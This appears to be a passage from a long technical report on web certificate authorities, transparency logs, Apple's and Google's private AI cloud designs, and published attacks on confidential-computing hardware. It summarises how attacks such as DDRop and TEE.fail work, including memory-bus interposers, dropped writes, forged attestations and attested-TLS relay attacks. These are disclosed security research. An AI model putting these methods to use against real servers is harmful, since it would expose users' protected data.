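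After months of debate, the browser makers agreed to withdraw trust in Symantec's certificates in stages. Google set out Chrome's schedule in *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017). Chrome would stop accepting new certificates from Symantec's old systems after 1 December 2017. From April 2018 it would reject certificates issued before June 2016, and from October 2018 it would reject all the rest. Companies could postpone the change on their own computers until January 2019 (Google, 2018). Symantec sold its certificate business to the authority DigiCert instead of rebuilding it.

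Removing Symantec took 21 months from Ayer's report and just over three years from the discovery of the google.com precertificate. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar within days, but they were responding to an active attack. The evidence against Symantec concerned poor controls, and removing it suddenly would have broken many legitimate websites. An authority with many customers is therefore harder to remove quickly, even though its failures can affect more people.

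### Entrust

In early 2024 an outside alert led Entrust, another long-established authority, to discover that about 26,668 of its EV certificates lacked a required link to its policy document. The case against Entrust involved neither an attack nor certificates for other people's domains, but industry rules still gave it five days to revoke the faulty certificates. According to Mozilla's *CA/Entrust Issues*, Entrust at first kept issuing faulty certificates, arguing that the missing link did not affect security and that revocation would harm customers. It later agreed to revoke them but had revoked only 55% by 1 May.

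Entrust had a point about the link, but an authority that cannot replace certificates promptly after a harmless mistake may also struggle to do so after a dangerous one. The browser makers objected mainly to the pattern of failures. Mozilla listed 15 incidents from that spring and seven earlier ones. Wilson (2024), in *Mozilla's Decision on Entrust's Root CA Certificates used for TLS*, wrote that Entrust's new commitments were not meaningfully different from the ones it had made in 2020 and broken.

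Google announced its decision on 27 June 2024 in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*, and Mozilla followed on 31 July. By default, Chrome would reject Entrust certificates issued from 12 November, and Firefox would reject those issued after 30 November. Websites could keep their existing certificates until they expired. This was possible because Chrome could determine a certificate's age from its log timestamps. Even if an authority backdates a certificate, it can't forge a timestamp signed by an independent log.

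The logs thus helped Google set a cut-off less than five months after its announcement, with much less disruption than in Symantec's case. Other software did not necessarily benefit. In *The Entrust Distrust Will Be More Disruptive Than Intended*, Ayer (2024) warned that many Linux and open-source programs also rely on Mozilla's list of trusted authorities. Entrust arranged to keep vetting applicants for another authority, SSL.com, which would issue the certificates and answer to Mozilla for any incidents.

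### Who watches and who enforces

A false certificate can do harm before anyone notices it in a log and gets it blocked. A company like Google can compare every new entry with a list of the certificates it ordered. Educated Guesswork points out that smaller sites may not have such a list, and outsiders can't necessarily tell which certificates are legitimate, so false ones for small sites could easily go unnoticed. The logs still help indirectly, because if one bad certificate comes to light, investigators can look up the others from the same authority, as Ayer and Google did with Symantec.

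Enforcement depends on a few browser makers, chiefly Google, Apple and Mozilla. They can end an authority's business in public website certificates by removing it from their lists, much as the AI gateway OpenRouter can stop sending requests to a provider. Google has especially broad influence because it makes Chrome, has run logs, and owns an authority, Google Trust Services. Browser rules used to require a timestamp from at least one Google log, but Zhang (2026) noted in *Embedded SCT distribution dashboard* that they no longer did.

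### The logs in 2025 and 2026

A monitor has to download an entire log to be sure of finding every false certificate, so its work increases as the log grows, even though proofs stay small. TechnologyChecker's *SSL Certificate Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) cites a Cloudflare count of 10.94 billion certificates logged in the first quarter of 2026. The number of distinct certificates was probably much lower, because authorities submit each one to several logs.

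Let's Encrypt is a non-profit authority that issues more than half of all certificates, by TechnologyChecker's figures. MerkleMap's *Static Certificate Transparency* quotes it as saying that its older logs cost close to seven figures a year to run. MerkleMap, which runs a search service for the logs, disputes this and estimates that the databases should cost no more than $100,000 to $200,000 a year on Amazon's cloud.

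A newer design, Static CT, uses caching and compression to make logs cheaper to run and easier to copy. Filippo Valsorda designed it with help from Let's Encrypt and others. Feisty Duck, a security newsletter, reported that the first such log cost about $10,000 a year and that a small independent operator, IPng Networks, had also joined. In *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*, Aas (2025) announced that Let's Encrypt would stop adding to its older logs on 30 November 2025 and shut them down on 28 February 2026. According to TechnologyChecker, about 17% of new log entries were going into Static CT logs by mid-2026. MerkleMap considers the design a step backward and has refused to support it.

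Although nobody can secretly delete an entry, an operator can switch off a whole log. Operators divide their logs by the certificates' expiry dates and retire each part after its certificates have expired. McPherrin (2026) announced one such round of closures in *Upcoming Let's Encrypt CT Log Changes*. The old entries no longer protect anyone's connection, but investigators may want them as evidence of an authority's past conduct. Google keeps copies of many retired logs. Valsorda (2025) argued in *Archiving Certificate Transparency Logs* that this could not continue forever and proposed storing the logs with the Internet Archive.

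DigiCert was due to close its logs for the second half of 2025 on 4 June 2026. The day before, Valsorda (2026) asked in *DigiCert - Shutdown old 2024 and 2025 logs* whether the company had considered archiving them. Copying each log from outside would take four million requests. DigiCert had not confirmed its rate limit, but at Valsorda's assumed rate of one request per second, each log would take about a month and a half to copy.

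## Apple Private Cloud Compute, and its move to Google's data centres

Apple Intelligence, the set of AI features on iPhones, iPads and Macs, uses small models on the device for simple jobs and larger models in the cloud for harder ones. The cloud part is called Private Cloud Compute (PCC). In its June 2024 announcement, *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple promised that nobody except the user, not even Apple staff, would have access to data sent to PCC. A device sends nothing to a PCC server, or node, until it has checked that the node runs software listed in a public log. Browsers apply a similar rule when they reject new website certificates that are missing from public logs.

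*Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026) found that an Apple device decides whether to send a request to the cloud and doesn't tell the user. On macOS 15.4, proofreading stayed on the device but summarising a text or an email used PCC, and no setting kept all processing on the device. The clinic in the earlier example would have had to run its own attestation check. An iPhone runs the check automatically, but the user has to trust Apple to write the checking program honestly.

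### Five requirements

Apple set five requirements for the system. One is stateless computation, which means that a node uses personal data only to answer the request and then deletes it, keeping no copy even in logs or for debugging. The node also regularly replaces the areas of memory that handle user data, in case anything remains there. It encrypts what it writes to disk with a key from the Secure Enclave, a security component built into Apple's chips. The Secure Enclave makes a new random key at every restart and doesn't store the old one, so nobody can read what the node wrote before the restart.

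A guarantee is enforceable if the technology upholds it without relying on staff to follow rules. Apple gives the example of a load balancer, which distributes requests among servers. In an ordinary service the load balancer may decrypt the traffic, so an engineer looking for a fault could end up logging thousands of prompts. PCC's load balancers never hold the keys, because the user's device encrypts each request directly to the nodes. A node runs only code that Apple has signed and can't load anything else once it is running.

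The requirement of no privileged runtime access means that even Apple's own engineers must not be able to override the protections, including during an outage. Administrators of large services can normally log in to a live server to inspect it. Apple left this access out of PCC, along with debugging tools and general-purpose logging. Only measurements and error reports that Apple has defined and reviewed in advance can leave a node.

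Non-targetability means that an attacker who wants a particular person's data has to attack the whole system, which Apple would be likely to notice. Because Apple assumed that some attackers could physically tamper with servers, it takes high-resolution images of each server's components before sealing the case and activating a tamper switch. At the data centre, several Apple teams check the server against independent records while an outside observer monitors the process. The server must pass this inspection before it gets the certificate that users' devices look for. These checks should make it very expensive to tamper with many servers. In case someone tampers with a few, Apple added target diffusion, which routes requests so that an attacker can't choose whose requests reach which server.

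Verifiable transparency means that outsiders can examine the software and confirm that Apple's data centres are running that same software. Apple enters the measurement of every production build in a public log, which uses hash-tree proofs like those for web certificates. It promised to publish the software itself within 90 days of the log entry, or sooner if it released a related update. A build can therefore run for weeks before outsiders see it, but the log entry stops Apple from publishing a cleaned-up version in its place.

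In October 2024 Apple also released a security guide, source code for some components, and a Virtual Research Environment that lets anyone run PCC's software on a Mac. It began paying rewards for reports of serious flaws, as Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* explains. But Apple doesn't offer reproducible builds, so outsiders can't compile the source code and reproduce the measurement in the log. To find out what a node does, they have to study the published machine code, which takes much more work.

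### What happens to one request

Suppose somebody asks an iPhone to summarise a long email from a doctor. The descriptions by Apple and by Dittmar and colleagues give roughly this sequence:

1. The iPhone identifies itself to an Apple service and gets a long-lived token showing that it may use PCC. Apple knows who is asking at this point but can't recognise the token later.
2. The iPhone exchanges the long-lived token for a batch of one-time tokens. It does this through a relay that another company runs. The relay sees the phone's network address but can't read the message. Apple's token service can read the message but sees only the relay's address.
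3. The load balancer offers the phone a small group of nodes that are likely to be free. It knows which model the phone needs but not who owns the phone.
4. The phone checks each node's certificate and attestation. It drops any node whose software isn't in the public log.
5. The phone encrypts the email with a new key, then encrypts a copy of that key for each node that passed. No other node can open the email.
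6. The phone sends everything through the relay, with a one-time token on the outside and the long-lived token inside the encryption. A server at the entrance checks the one-time token and passes the request on. One node decrypts the email, checks the long-lived token, returns a summary and deletes the data.

The phone can skip the first two steps while it still has valid tokens.

Apple uses RSA blind signatures, which let it sign a token without being able to recognise it later. In simplified form, the signing service has a secret number *d* and publishes two others, *e* and *N*. All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by *N*. Let *m* be the token. The phone picks a random number *r* and sends *m*·*r*ᵉ. The service raises this to the power *d* and returns (*m*·*r*ᵉ)ᵈ, which equals *m*ᵈ·*r* because *e* and *d* cancel each other out. The phone divides by *r* to get *m*ᵈ, a valid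 signature on *m*. Anyone can check the signature by raising it to the power *e*, which gives *m* again. The service receives only *m*·*r*ᵉ, which looks random, so it can't connect the finished token with the phone that requested it.

### Why an attacker can't pick a victim

In an ordinary cloud, an attacker who has tampered with one server and controls the load balancer can send that server everything from one account or network address. PCC's load balancer receives no account information, and every request arrives from the relay's address. To sort requests by origin, the attacker would also have to compromise the company running the relay. Apple also designed node selection so that statistical checks could reveal a load balancer that favours particular nodes.

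For example, if an attacker has compromised 1% of the nodes and the phone encrypts a request to 10 nodes picked at random, the chance that at least one of the 10 is compromised is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. In the other 90.4% of cases, no compromised node can decrypt the request, even if it gets a copy. The attacker can't choose whose requests fall into the 9.6%. If the phone instead encrypted each request to every node, any compromised node could decrypt any request it received.

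An honest load balancer passes the request to only one of the ten nodes, which lowers the risk to 1%. But over 100 requests, a user has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of reaching a bad node at least once. Target diffusion prevents an attacker from going after a chosen person, but it does little for the average user if many nodes are bad. Apple relies on its hardware checks to keep bad nodes rare. If they keep the share of bad nodes down to 0.01%, the risk over 100 requests falls to about 1%.

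A prompt can also identify its sender. The doctor's email probably contains the patient's name, and no relay can remove that.

### What outsiders have found

The security firm Trail of Bits assessed the plans when Apple announced them (*PCC*, 2024) and called the design far better than many existing ones. It added that Apple could keep its promise to retain nothing only if it used PCC to run models and not to train them, because a trained model retains some information from its training data.

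Dittmar and colleagues went further and reverse-engineered the software on Apple's devices. They confirmed that the devices use the PCC protocol. The answers they received didn't depend on earlier requests, but this is only weak evidence that the nodes delete requests, because a node could store one without using it in later answers.

They also altered the tokens on their own devices to find out which checks Apple's servers made. A "one-time" token worked between two and five times. Tokens from one Mac worked on another, although according to Apple's documentation the node checked that the one-time and long-lived tokens belonged together. The nodes also accepted long-lived tokens with the signature blanked out. Apple's published source code includes a check for that signature, but it apparently wasn't active. These gaps mainly weaken Apple's defences against people who overuse the service,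 and none lets a stranger read a prompt, but they show that the published code was an unreliable guide to what the servers did.

One privacy finding is that a node can tell which of the requests it handles came from the same phone. With each request, the node receives a one-time token, the phone's long-lived token, and a random value, called a salt, that ties the two together. An attacker who controlled several nodes could use this to group one person's requests over time, and a name in any of them would identify the person behind all of them. Apple limits the danger by giving these three values only to the node that processes the request.

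Dittmar and colleagues reported all their findings to Apple before publication. Apple thanked them and clarified its documentation, but did not change the protocol or the checks.

Apple did fix a more serious flaw. A researcher at the security company Sentry found that an attacker could interfere with the program that sets up a node at startup, before the normal protections are running. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes how the researcher used the flaw to write files with full system privileges and redirect the node's telemetry (its operating reports) to an outside server, bypassing the rule that only approved data may leave a node. According to Apple's description, which Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026) reproduces, the attacker would need a privileged position in the network. Apple published the flaw on 18 May 2026 and paid a $150,000 reward.

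Attestation did not protect against this flaw because the flaw was in Apple's genuine, published software. But the researcher found it with the Virtual Research Environment, which Apple had released to help researchers find such flaws. A provider that kept its server software secret would have had to find the flaw itself or wait for an attacker to find it.

Software inspection can't show whether anyone has tampered with the hardware, so Apple also hired the accounting firm Ernst & Young (EY) to examine how it prepares new nodes. EY's *2026 Apple PCC SOC 3 Report* (2026) concluded that Apple's controls were effective from May 2025 to April 2026. Each node has to pass five checks before it gets a certificate, and more than one person must approve the process. EY did not assess the AI service itself or physical security at the Digital Realty, Equinix and NEXTDC buildings where Apple uses space.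 The report states these exclusions openly, unlike the audit of Symantec's partner CrossCert.

### The move to Google Cloud

All these tests and audits concern servers that Apple designed around its own chips. On 8 June 2026, Apple announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that some requests would run on Google's servers instead. Apple had built its newest models with technology from Google's Gemini models, and it wanted more computing power for complex reasoning and for agents that use other software. Fierce Network's *Apple tries to prove trust is portable* identifies the model on Google Cloud as AFM 3 Cloud Pro, one of three new server models. Apple's own servers remain in service.

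Jason Andersen, an analyst, told Fierce Network that he thought Apple needed to run the new features close to the Gemini models to make them perform well. He added that renting from a company with more data-centre expertise might be cheaper. Jonathan Sandhu, a systems architect quoted in InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time*, called the design an engineering solution to "a business dependency problem".

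*Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) describes how the Google servers combine protections from three companies. Intel's processors use a feature called TDX to run virtual machines inside TEEs, and Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs have their own TEEs. Google's Titan chip checks that the server starts with the right firmware, the low-level software that controls its hardware.

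Any customer can rent confidential machines of this general kind, but Apple added several measures. Customers usually rely on the TEE to protect them from the host, the software that runs the server underneath. Apple does not rely on the TEE alone, partly because of side channels. It counts everything from the firmware to the application as part of the trusted computing base, so the host has to meet the same rules on published software and staff access. Apple and Google wrote an open-source host system for this purpose. An attacker would have to take control of the host, which Apple has tried to lock down, before exploiting a weakness in Intel's isolation from it.

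Apple also keeps a ledger of all the Google hardware in the PCC fleet. Like the certificate logs, it accepts new entries, but existing ones can't be changed without detection. If an attacker added a server to the fleet, the server would either be missing from the ledger or permanently recorded in it. The ledger can't show whether someone has tampered with a listed server since Apple recorded it.

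Apple requires components that could leak user data if compromised to have attestation from at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. Suppose each of two vendors has a 1% chance of losing control of its signing key in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance of both happening in the same year is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%. With web certificates, by contrast, one authority's failure is enough to let an attacker impersonate a site.

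InfoQ concludes that an attacker who compromised only one of Intel, Nvidia or Google could not break the chain of verification. Apple's wording is narrower, since it covers only components that could leak data, and Apple doesn't list them. A second signature also doesn't strengthen the memory protection. The prompt passes through both Intel's and Nvidia's hardware, so a serious flaw in either could expose the prompt, and researchers have already defeated Intel's and AMD's memory encryption with physical attacks.

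The remaining measures limit what an intruder could do from inside. The private keys that decrypt requests are in their own confidential virtual machine, which receives no input from outside. A malformed request that took over the program reading it would therefore not reach the keys directly, although the program and the keys may share a physical computer. A separate process reads each request first. Several requests share the inference software, but the system replaces it after a short time, so an intruder who got in would soon have to start again.

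### Who must be trusted now

| Part of the system | Apple's own nodes | PCC on Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Main processor | Apple | Intel |
| Chips that run the model | Apple | Nvidia |
| Roots of trust | Apple's Secure Enclave | Google's Titan plus other vendors' hardware, with at least two independent roots for critical components |
| Owner of the servers | Apple | Google |
| Approval of the software | Apple | Apple |

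Before June 2026, users had to trust Apple for almost everything, with the relay company and the owners of the rented buildings as the main exceptions. On Google Cloud, users still have to trust Apple, because its devices accept only software that Apple has approved. They now also rely on Intel's and Nvidia's chips, and on Google to guard the servers. The dual roots make it harder for one of these companies to deceive users on its own, but there are more places where something could go wrong.

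flyingpenguin's *Apple WWDC Announces Privacy Leap Off a Cliff*, a post on a security blog, objects that Apple repeated an identical privacy promise although its Secure Enclave was no longer part of the system. The post also complains about the lack of reproducible builds. The complaint about builds applies equally to Apple's own nodes, where outsiders can at least inspect the machine code. The objection about the Secure Enclave is stronger. Apple's five requirements haven't changed, but on Google Cloud it can't rely on the years of scrutiny that its own chips have had in iPhones.

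Sandhu also warned that a government might make demands of Google that it would not make of Apple. If the design works, Google has no readable prompts to hand over. A government could still order Google to tamper with its servers, but the ledger and the second root of trust would help protect against this. Changing the software would be harder to hide, because Apple would have to approve the new version and enter it in the public log.

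Users can't choose between the two kinds of server on these grounds unless they know which one handles a request. In June 2026 a developer asked on Apple's forum, in a post titled *Private Cloud Compute trust model across multiple cloud vendors*, how to find out where PCC had processed a request, whether the original guarantees held for every hardware vendor, and whether companies could keep their data in one region. A copy of the page saved that month shows no answers.

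### How far the rollout had come

Apple said in June that PCC on Google Cloud would move gradually towards "the complete set of protections" during a summer preview. It didn't say which protections were missing at the start. Apple also promised to publish all the software, give researchers access to live nodes through its reward programme, and update the security guide later in 2026.

As scheduled, Apple opened PCC to requests from outside developers when it released iOS 27 in September. Dittmar and colleagues had previously managed to send such requests only by switching off protections on their own Macs. Scott (2026), in *Hedy AI Brings Apple (NASDAQ: AAPL) Private Cloud Compute To Its Meeting Assistant*, reports that one meeting assistant offered PCC as an option from the launch.

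Evidence about the protections is thinner and runs only to October. Apple's security research blog had no new post about PCC between 8 June and 9 October, so Apple had not announced there that the protections were complete or that researchers could use live Google nodes. The best record of the guide comes from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' published terms. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) shows that Apple expanded the guide's front page on 7 July, but the new list of topics had no chapter on Google Cloud. The front page changed once more on 14 August, which ConductAtlas rates as a minor change, and was still the same on 21 October, according to its *Apple Private Cloud Compute Security Guide*. Apple may have met its promises later in the year, but for months users relied on the Google servers without the detailed documentation that existed for Apple's own.

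The July list also shows that PCC now does much more. In 2024 Apple described a system that deletes each request after answering it. ConductAtlas records new entries for an agent that carries out tasks with tools on several nodes, for the analysis of home security videos, and for a "Multi-Turn Agent" that keeps a connection open and holds "bounded cross-request state". The agent needs earlier messages to hold a conversation. Keeping them need not break the promise of stateless computation if the node deletes everything when the conversation ends, but researchers now have to check when that happens and what limits apply to the stored data. When a task needs information from servers outside PCC, Apple uses private information retrieval, a cryptographic method that lets a node look up a record without revealing which one.

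### Google's Private AI Compute

Google launched a similar service for its own users, Private AI Compute, in November 2025, starting with Pixel 10 features such as summaries of recordings. MacRumors' *Google Announces Its Own Version of Apple's Private Cloud Compute* describes a design in which Gemini models run on Google's own AI chips inside hardware enclaves, and phones use attestation and encrypted connections to reach them. Google promises that its engineers can't see the data. Google makes the chips, models and phones and runs the data centres, so its users depend on one company, much as users of Apple's original nodes do.

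*Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Google has since published a technical description, a tamper-proof public record of its server software and independent audit results. Devices will be able to check the software before they send personal data.

Google's service also began by erasing everything at the end of each task. In September 2026, Google announced plans for a permanent memory, so that an assistant could continue a conversation on another device. Each user's information would be stored in an encrypted database, with the keys kept only on the user's devices. When the assistant needed the information, the device would open an encrypted connection to an enclave, which would decrypt the data, answer the request, save anything new and encrypt the database again. An attacker who breaks into an enclave of a stateless service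 gets only the requests it is handling at the time, but adding a memory could also expose whatever the assistant has stored about those users.

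## Attacks on the hardware behind confidential computing

Apple's service on Google Cloud depends on Intel processors and Nvidia GPUs that other private AI services also use. Between autumn 2025 and September 2026, researchers published four physical attacks on Intel's and AMD's server processors, the cheapest of which required about $50 of equipment. Intel and AMD replied that they had never promised to protect a server from someone who can open it. Other researchers found that an app can check a genuine server and still send its data to a different one.

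### What the chips encrypt and sign

A processor works on unencrypted data inside the chip, but most of a server's memory sits in separate modules, connected by wires called the memory bus. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP encrypt whatever a confidential virtual machine sends over those wires. As Gloria Z (2026) explains in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, the keys stay in hardware registers that no software can read. The hypervisor still allocates the virtual machine's memory but can read it only in encrypted form. The chip also tracks which virtual machine owns which part of memory, so that a malicious hypervisor can't quietly reassign it. Intel's older SGX works similarly but protects a single program.

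For attestation, the chip signs the virtual machine's measurement with a key that the chipmaker has certified. An Nvidia GPU in confidential mode signs a separate report about itself.

The chipmakers' documents limit these promises. Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model* covers an administrator who tries to read a virtual machine's memory or attach a debugger to it. It excludes flaws in the inference software, prompts logged by the application, side channels and physical attacks. AMD also excludes physical attacks from the scope of SEV-SNP. Intel (2025) cites a 2021 paper in which it had already described the limits of its memory encryption against physical attackers.

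The exclusion of side channels already matters for AI services. Unmitigated Risk, a security blog, describes a 2026 attack called TDXRay that reconstructed users' prompts word for word from an encrypted TDX virtual machine. The attackers did this without breaking any encryption, by watching which parts of the processor's cache the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) was using.

### Why fast memory encryption is weaker

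A processor reads and writes memory constantly, so the encryption has to be very fast. Intel uses a method called AES-XTS. In simplified form, it turns a block of data *P* into

*C* = *E*(*P* ⊕ *T*) ⊕ *T*

where *E* is encryption with a secret key, ⊕ combines two strings of bits, and *T* is a secret value that depends on the block's address. Nothing in the formula changes with time. If a program writes the same data to the same address twice, the same scrambled block crosses the bus both times.

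An eavesdropper can use these repetitions to build a dictionary. Suppose a block can hold only the values 0 to 9. If the eavesdropper can get the protected software to write each value there once, ten recordings are enough to recognise any later value. A 128-bit key has far too many possible values for a dictionary, but software often processes a key a few bits at a time and writes small intermediate results to memory.

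The second weakness is that the processor can't detect outdated data. If a block records that an account has access, and the software later updates it to revoke that access, an attacker can restore the access by putting back the old encrypted block or by keeping the new one from arriving. Either way, the processor reads the old block, which still decrypts correctly because it was once valid.

Intel's first version of SGX checked freshness, but it was designed for desktop computers and initially protected only 128 megabytes of memory. According to The Hacker News (2025), a cybersecurity news site, chipmakers later dropped this check so they could protect much more memory.

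### Four attacks in a year

All four attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board fitted between a memory module and the server. The attacker must also control the server's operating system or hypervisor, as a cloud operator normally does. WireTap and TEE.fail read traffic on the memory bus, while Battering RAM and DDRop interfere with it.

| Attack | Equipment | Products affected | How it undermines attestation |
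|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | About $50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 memory | A backdoored AMD virtual machine passes as a genuine one |
| WireTap (2025) | Up to about $1,000 | Intel SGX with DDR4 memory | The attacker obtains an SGX signing key |
| TEE.fail (October 2025) | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | The attacker obtains signing keys, which also undermines checks on Nvidia GPUs |
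| DDRop (September 2026) | $159 in parts | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | A backdoored TDX virtual machine passes as a genuine one |

Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, uses an interposer that behaves normally while the server starts, then silently redirects protected addresses to places the attacker controls. Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, describes two results. The researchers replayed encrypted data from a victim's enclave into their own enclave, which decrypted it. On AMD's chips, they also recorded the encrypted measurement of a legitimate virtual machine and put it back while a malicious one was starting, so AMD's security processor attested that the malicious machine was legitimate.

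WireTap, by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue, used the dictionary method against SGX. Earlier estimates put the cost of equipment for recording a memory bus at around $170,000. Researchers at the same universities soon extended the work to DDR5, the newer type of memory that TDX servers use. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the resulting attack, TEE.fail, took keys from both TDX and SEV-SNP, even with AMD's Ciphertext Hiding option switched on. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors, as well as Xeon 6, as affected.

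TEE.fail's equipment was bulky, and the attacker had to slow the memory down so that second-hand laboratory instruments could keep up, which made the attack easier to notice. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) avoids these problems with a compact board that runs at full DDR5 speed and takes minutes to install. Parts for one set cost $159 when building ten, excluding labour and research.

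DDRop drops selected writes to memory, so the processor later reads old data as if it were new. On TDX, the researchers dropped the writes that should have cleared a new page table, the list of where a virtual machine's memory is. Old entries they had prepared stayed in place and gave their own virtual machine access to any address in the server's memory. They could then switch a victim's virtual machine into debug mode, with a 50% chance of success per attempt, and copy its memory in plain text. Afterwards they restored the original data, and the victim's attestation looked the same as before.

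They also started a backdoored virtual machine and overwrote its measurement with that of a trusted one. The researchers call DDRop the first interposer attack to break both the secrecy and the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026). DDRop can interfere with protected virtual machines on AMD's chips, but De Meulemeester and colleagues report forged attestations only for TDX.

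### What a forged attestation does to a remote user

Suppose the clinic's app checks the server's signed report before sending a patient's letter. The report has a valid signature, the app's own random number and the expected measurement. With DDRop, a report can pass all three checks even though the virtual machine contains a backdoor. The app can't detect the backdoor because a remote user has only the report to check.

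A stolen signing key is worse in one respect, because its holder can sign a report for software running on an ordinary, unprotected computer, even long after removing the interposer. If the app accepts a report from any genuine Intel chip, the clinic depends on the physical security of every such chip, including those in buildings its provider has never used. Websites had the same problem with certificate authorities, any of which could issue a certificate for any site. Intel can revoke a key it knows is stolen, but the theft leaves no public trace. Unmitigated Risk also notes that in 2022, vulnerable SGX machines still passed as trusted months after researchers disclosed the flaws.

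A false report from the processor can undermine the GPU's report too, because a real Nvidia GPU may report its identity correctly while connected to a virtual machine that is falsely presented as confidential. SecurityWeek reports that the TEE.fail researchers could use stolen keys to compromise Nvidia's confidential computing as well as Intel's.

### "Out of scope"

Intel said it did not plan to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws, for WireTap or Battering RAM because this type of memory encryption offers limited secrecy, and no protection against altered or replayed data, when an attacker has physical access. It said TEE.fail did not change its position. AMD also declined to provide a fix, both in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, which concerns the kind of address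 redirection used in Battering RAM.

The makers' position is consistent with their technical papers, but customers buy confidential computing to shield their data even from the cloud provider, which is how KU Leuven describes its purpose. The provider owns the building, employs the technicians and can open the server at any time. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) raises this objection to the makers' replies. De Meulemeester and colleagues add that someone could plant an interposer during a server's delivery, or a government could compel access.

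The exclusion makes sense for a customer who trusts a large provider's guards and inspections but worries about hackers or remote administrators. An attacker has to visit each machine to install an interposer, which limits mass surveillance and creates a risk of getting caught. The exclusion makes much less sense for a customer who wants protection from the provider itself, or who doesn't know who is hosting the server.

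Excluding physical attacks also makes a maker's security record look better. *Breaking the Root of Trust*, Intel's review of flaws from 2023 to 2025, states that outsiders had found no break in the core guarantees of Intel's latest platforms. This claim can be true only if it excludes physical attacks like TEE.fail.

Some attacks work without opening the server. *Mior* (2026) is a software-only attack in which a malicious hypervisor misdirects AMD's security processor while the server is starting. The hypervisor can then read protected memory or forge valid attestation reports. *SKYFALL* recovers data from SEV-SNP virtual machines through traces left in the processor's cache. AMD assigned SKYFALL a CVE, as makers generally do for flaws they accept responsibility for fixing.

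### A genuine server at the wrong end of the connection

Even a perfect chip protects a user's data only if the data reaches it. An app uses an ordinary TLS certificate to check whose server it has reached. In some forms of attested TLS, the server sends its attestation report in place of the certificate. Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026) showed in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* that the app can then verify that some genuine TEE is running the right software, but not whose machine it is. An attacker can therefore divert the connection to another machine of the same kind, which Sardar (2025) notes may be in the same data centre or a different one. An attacker with an interposer would need to compromise only one machine to receive everybody's diverted connections.

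In a relay attack, the app receives a genuine attestation report from the right server but sends its data to an attacker's computer. A TLS connection is protected by a secret that the two sides create when they connect. The app picks a random number *x* and sends *g*ˣ, and the server picks *y* and sends *g*ʸ. Both can then compute *g*ˣʸ, but an eavesdropper can't. If an attacker takes the server's place in this exchange, the app shares a secret with the attacker instead. The report therefore needs to be tied to the secret for that connection.

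In *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026) examined seven ways of tying a server's attestation report to a TLS connection during the handshake that opens the connection. They used ProVerif, a program that looks for attacks on a mathematical model of a protocol. They required that if an app accepts a report on a connection with secret *x*, and a server issued that report on a connection with secret *y*, then *x* equals *y*.

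| | What the signed report includes | Known use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The app's random number from the TLS handshake | Meta's original design |
| 2 | A separate random number for attestation | |
| 3 | A value computed from the app's first message (the "early exporter") | |
| 4 | The server's public key | |
| 5 | 2 and 3 together | |
| 6 | 2 and 4 together | Edgeless Systems' Contrast, Cocos AI, a Confidential Computing Consortium prototype, and Meta's updated specification |
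| 7 | 2, 3 and 4 together | A draft internet standard |

All seven failed. An attacker can pass on a random number or a first message, and a public key helps only while the matching private key stays secret. None of the seven includes *g*ˣʸ itself.

The best-known system on the list is Meta's Private Processing, which runs AI features for WhatsApp inside TEEs so that Meta can't read the messages. In the researchers' simplified model of Meta's original design, a phone connects to an attacker, who forwards the phone's random number to a genuine server. The server returns a report containing that number, and the attacker passes it back without needing to steal a key. The phone accepts the report and encrypts its data for the attacker. Trail of Bits, which also assessed Apple's plans, had audited Meta's system without finding this attack. Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina write in *TLS and TEEs* that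 the audit didn't use formal methods such as ProVerif.

The attack is harder on Cocos AI, a platform on which several parties can compute on shared data. Miladinovic and colleagues, who work on Cocos AI, stress that the attacker must first extract a private key from the TEE, and that the software makes a new key for every connection. An attacker who can extract a key might be able to read the data directly. But keys can also leak in other ways. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, give the example of AMD Zen 5 processors that could return insufficiently random numbers while reporting success. If software used such numbers to make a key, an attacker might guess it.

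### CVE-2026-33697 and its fixes

The researchers reported the flaw privately in October 2025, and it entered the CVE catalogue on 26 March 2026 with a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. OSV's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) covers only Cocos AI, versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2, although the same weakness affects the other systems. No patch existed at the time. OSV advised users to keep firmware current and check every field of the attestation report, which reduces the risk but does not remove it. CVEFeed's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) lists only versions before 0.9.0 as affected, which suggests that 0.9.0 fixed the flaw. In August, Cocos AI published two more advisories about its attested connections, both scored 9.1.

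One repair is to include a value derived from the connection's secret in the server's signature during the handshake. This ties the report to the keys that protect the handshake, but the researchers doubt that any method used only during the handshake can tie it to the keys that protect the user's data. They recommend attesting after the handshake, when both sides have those keys. The app must then send nothing sensitive until it has checked the report.

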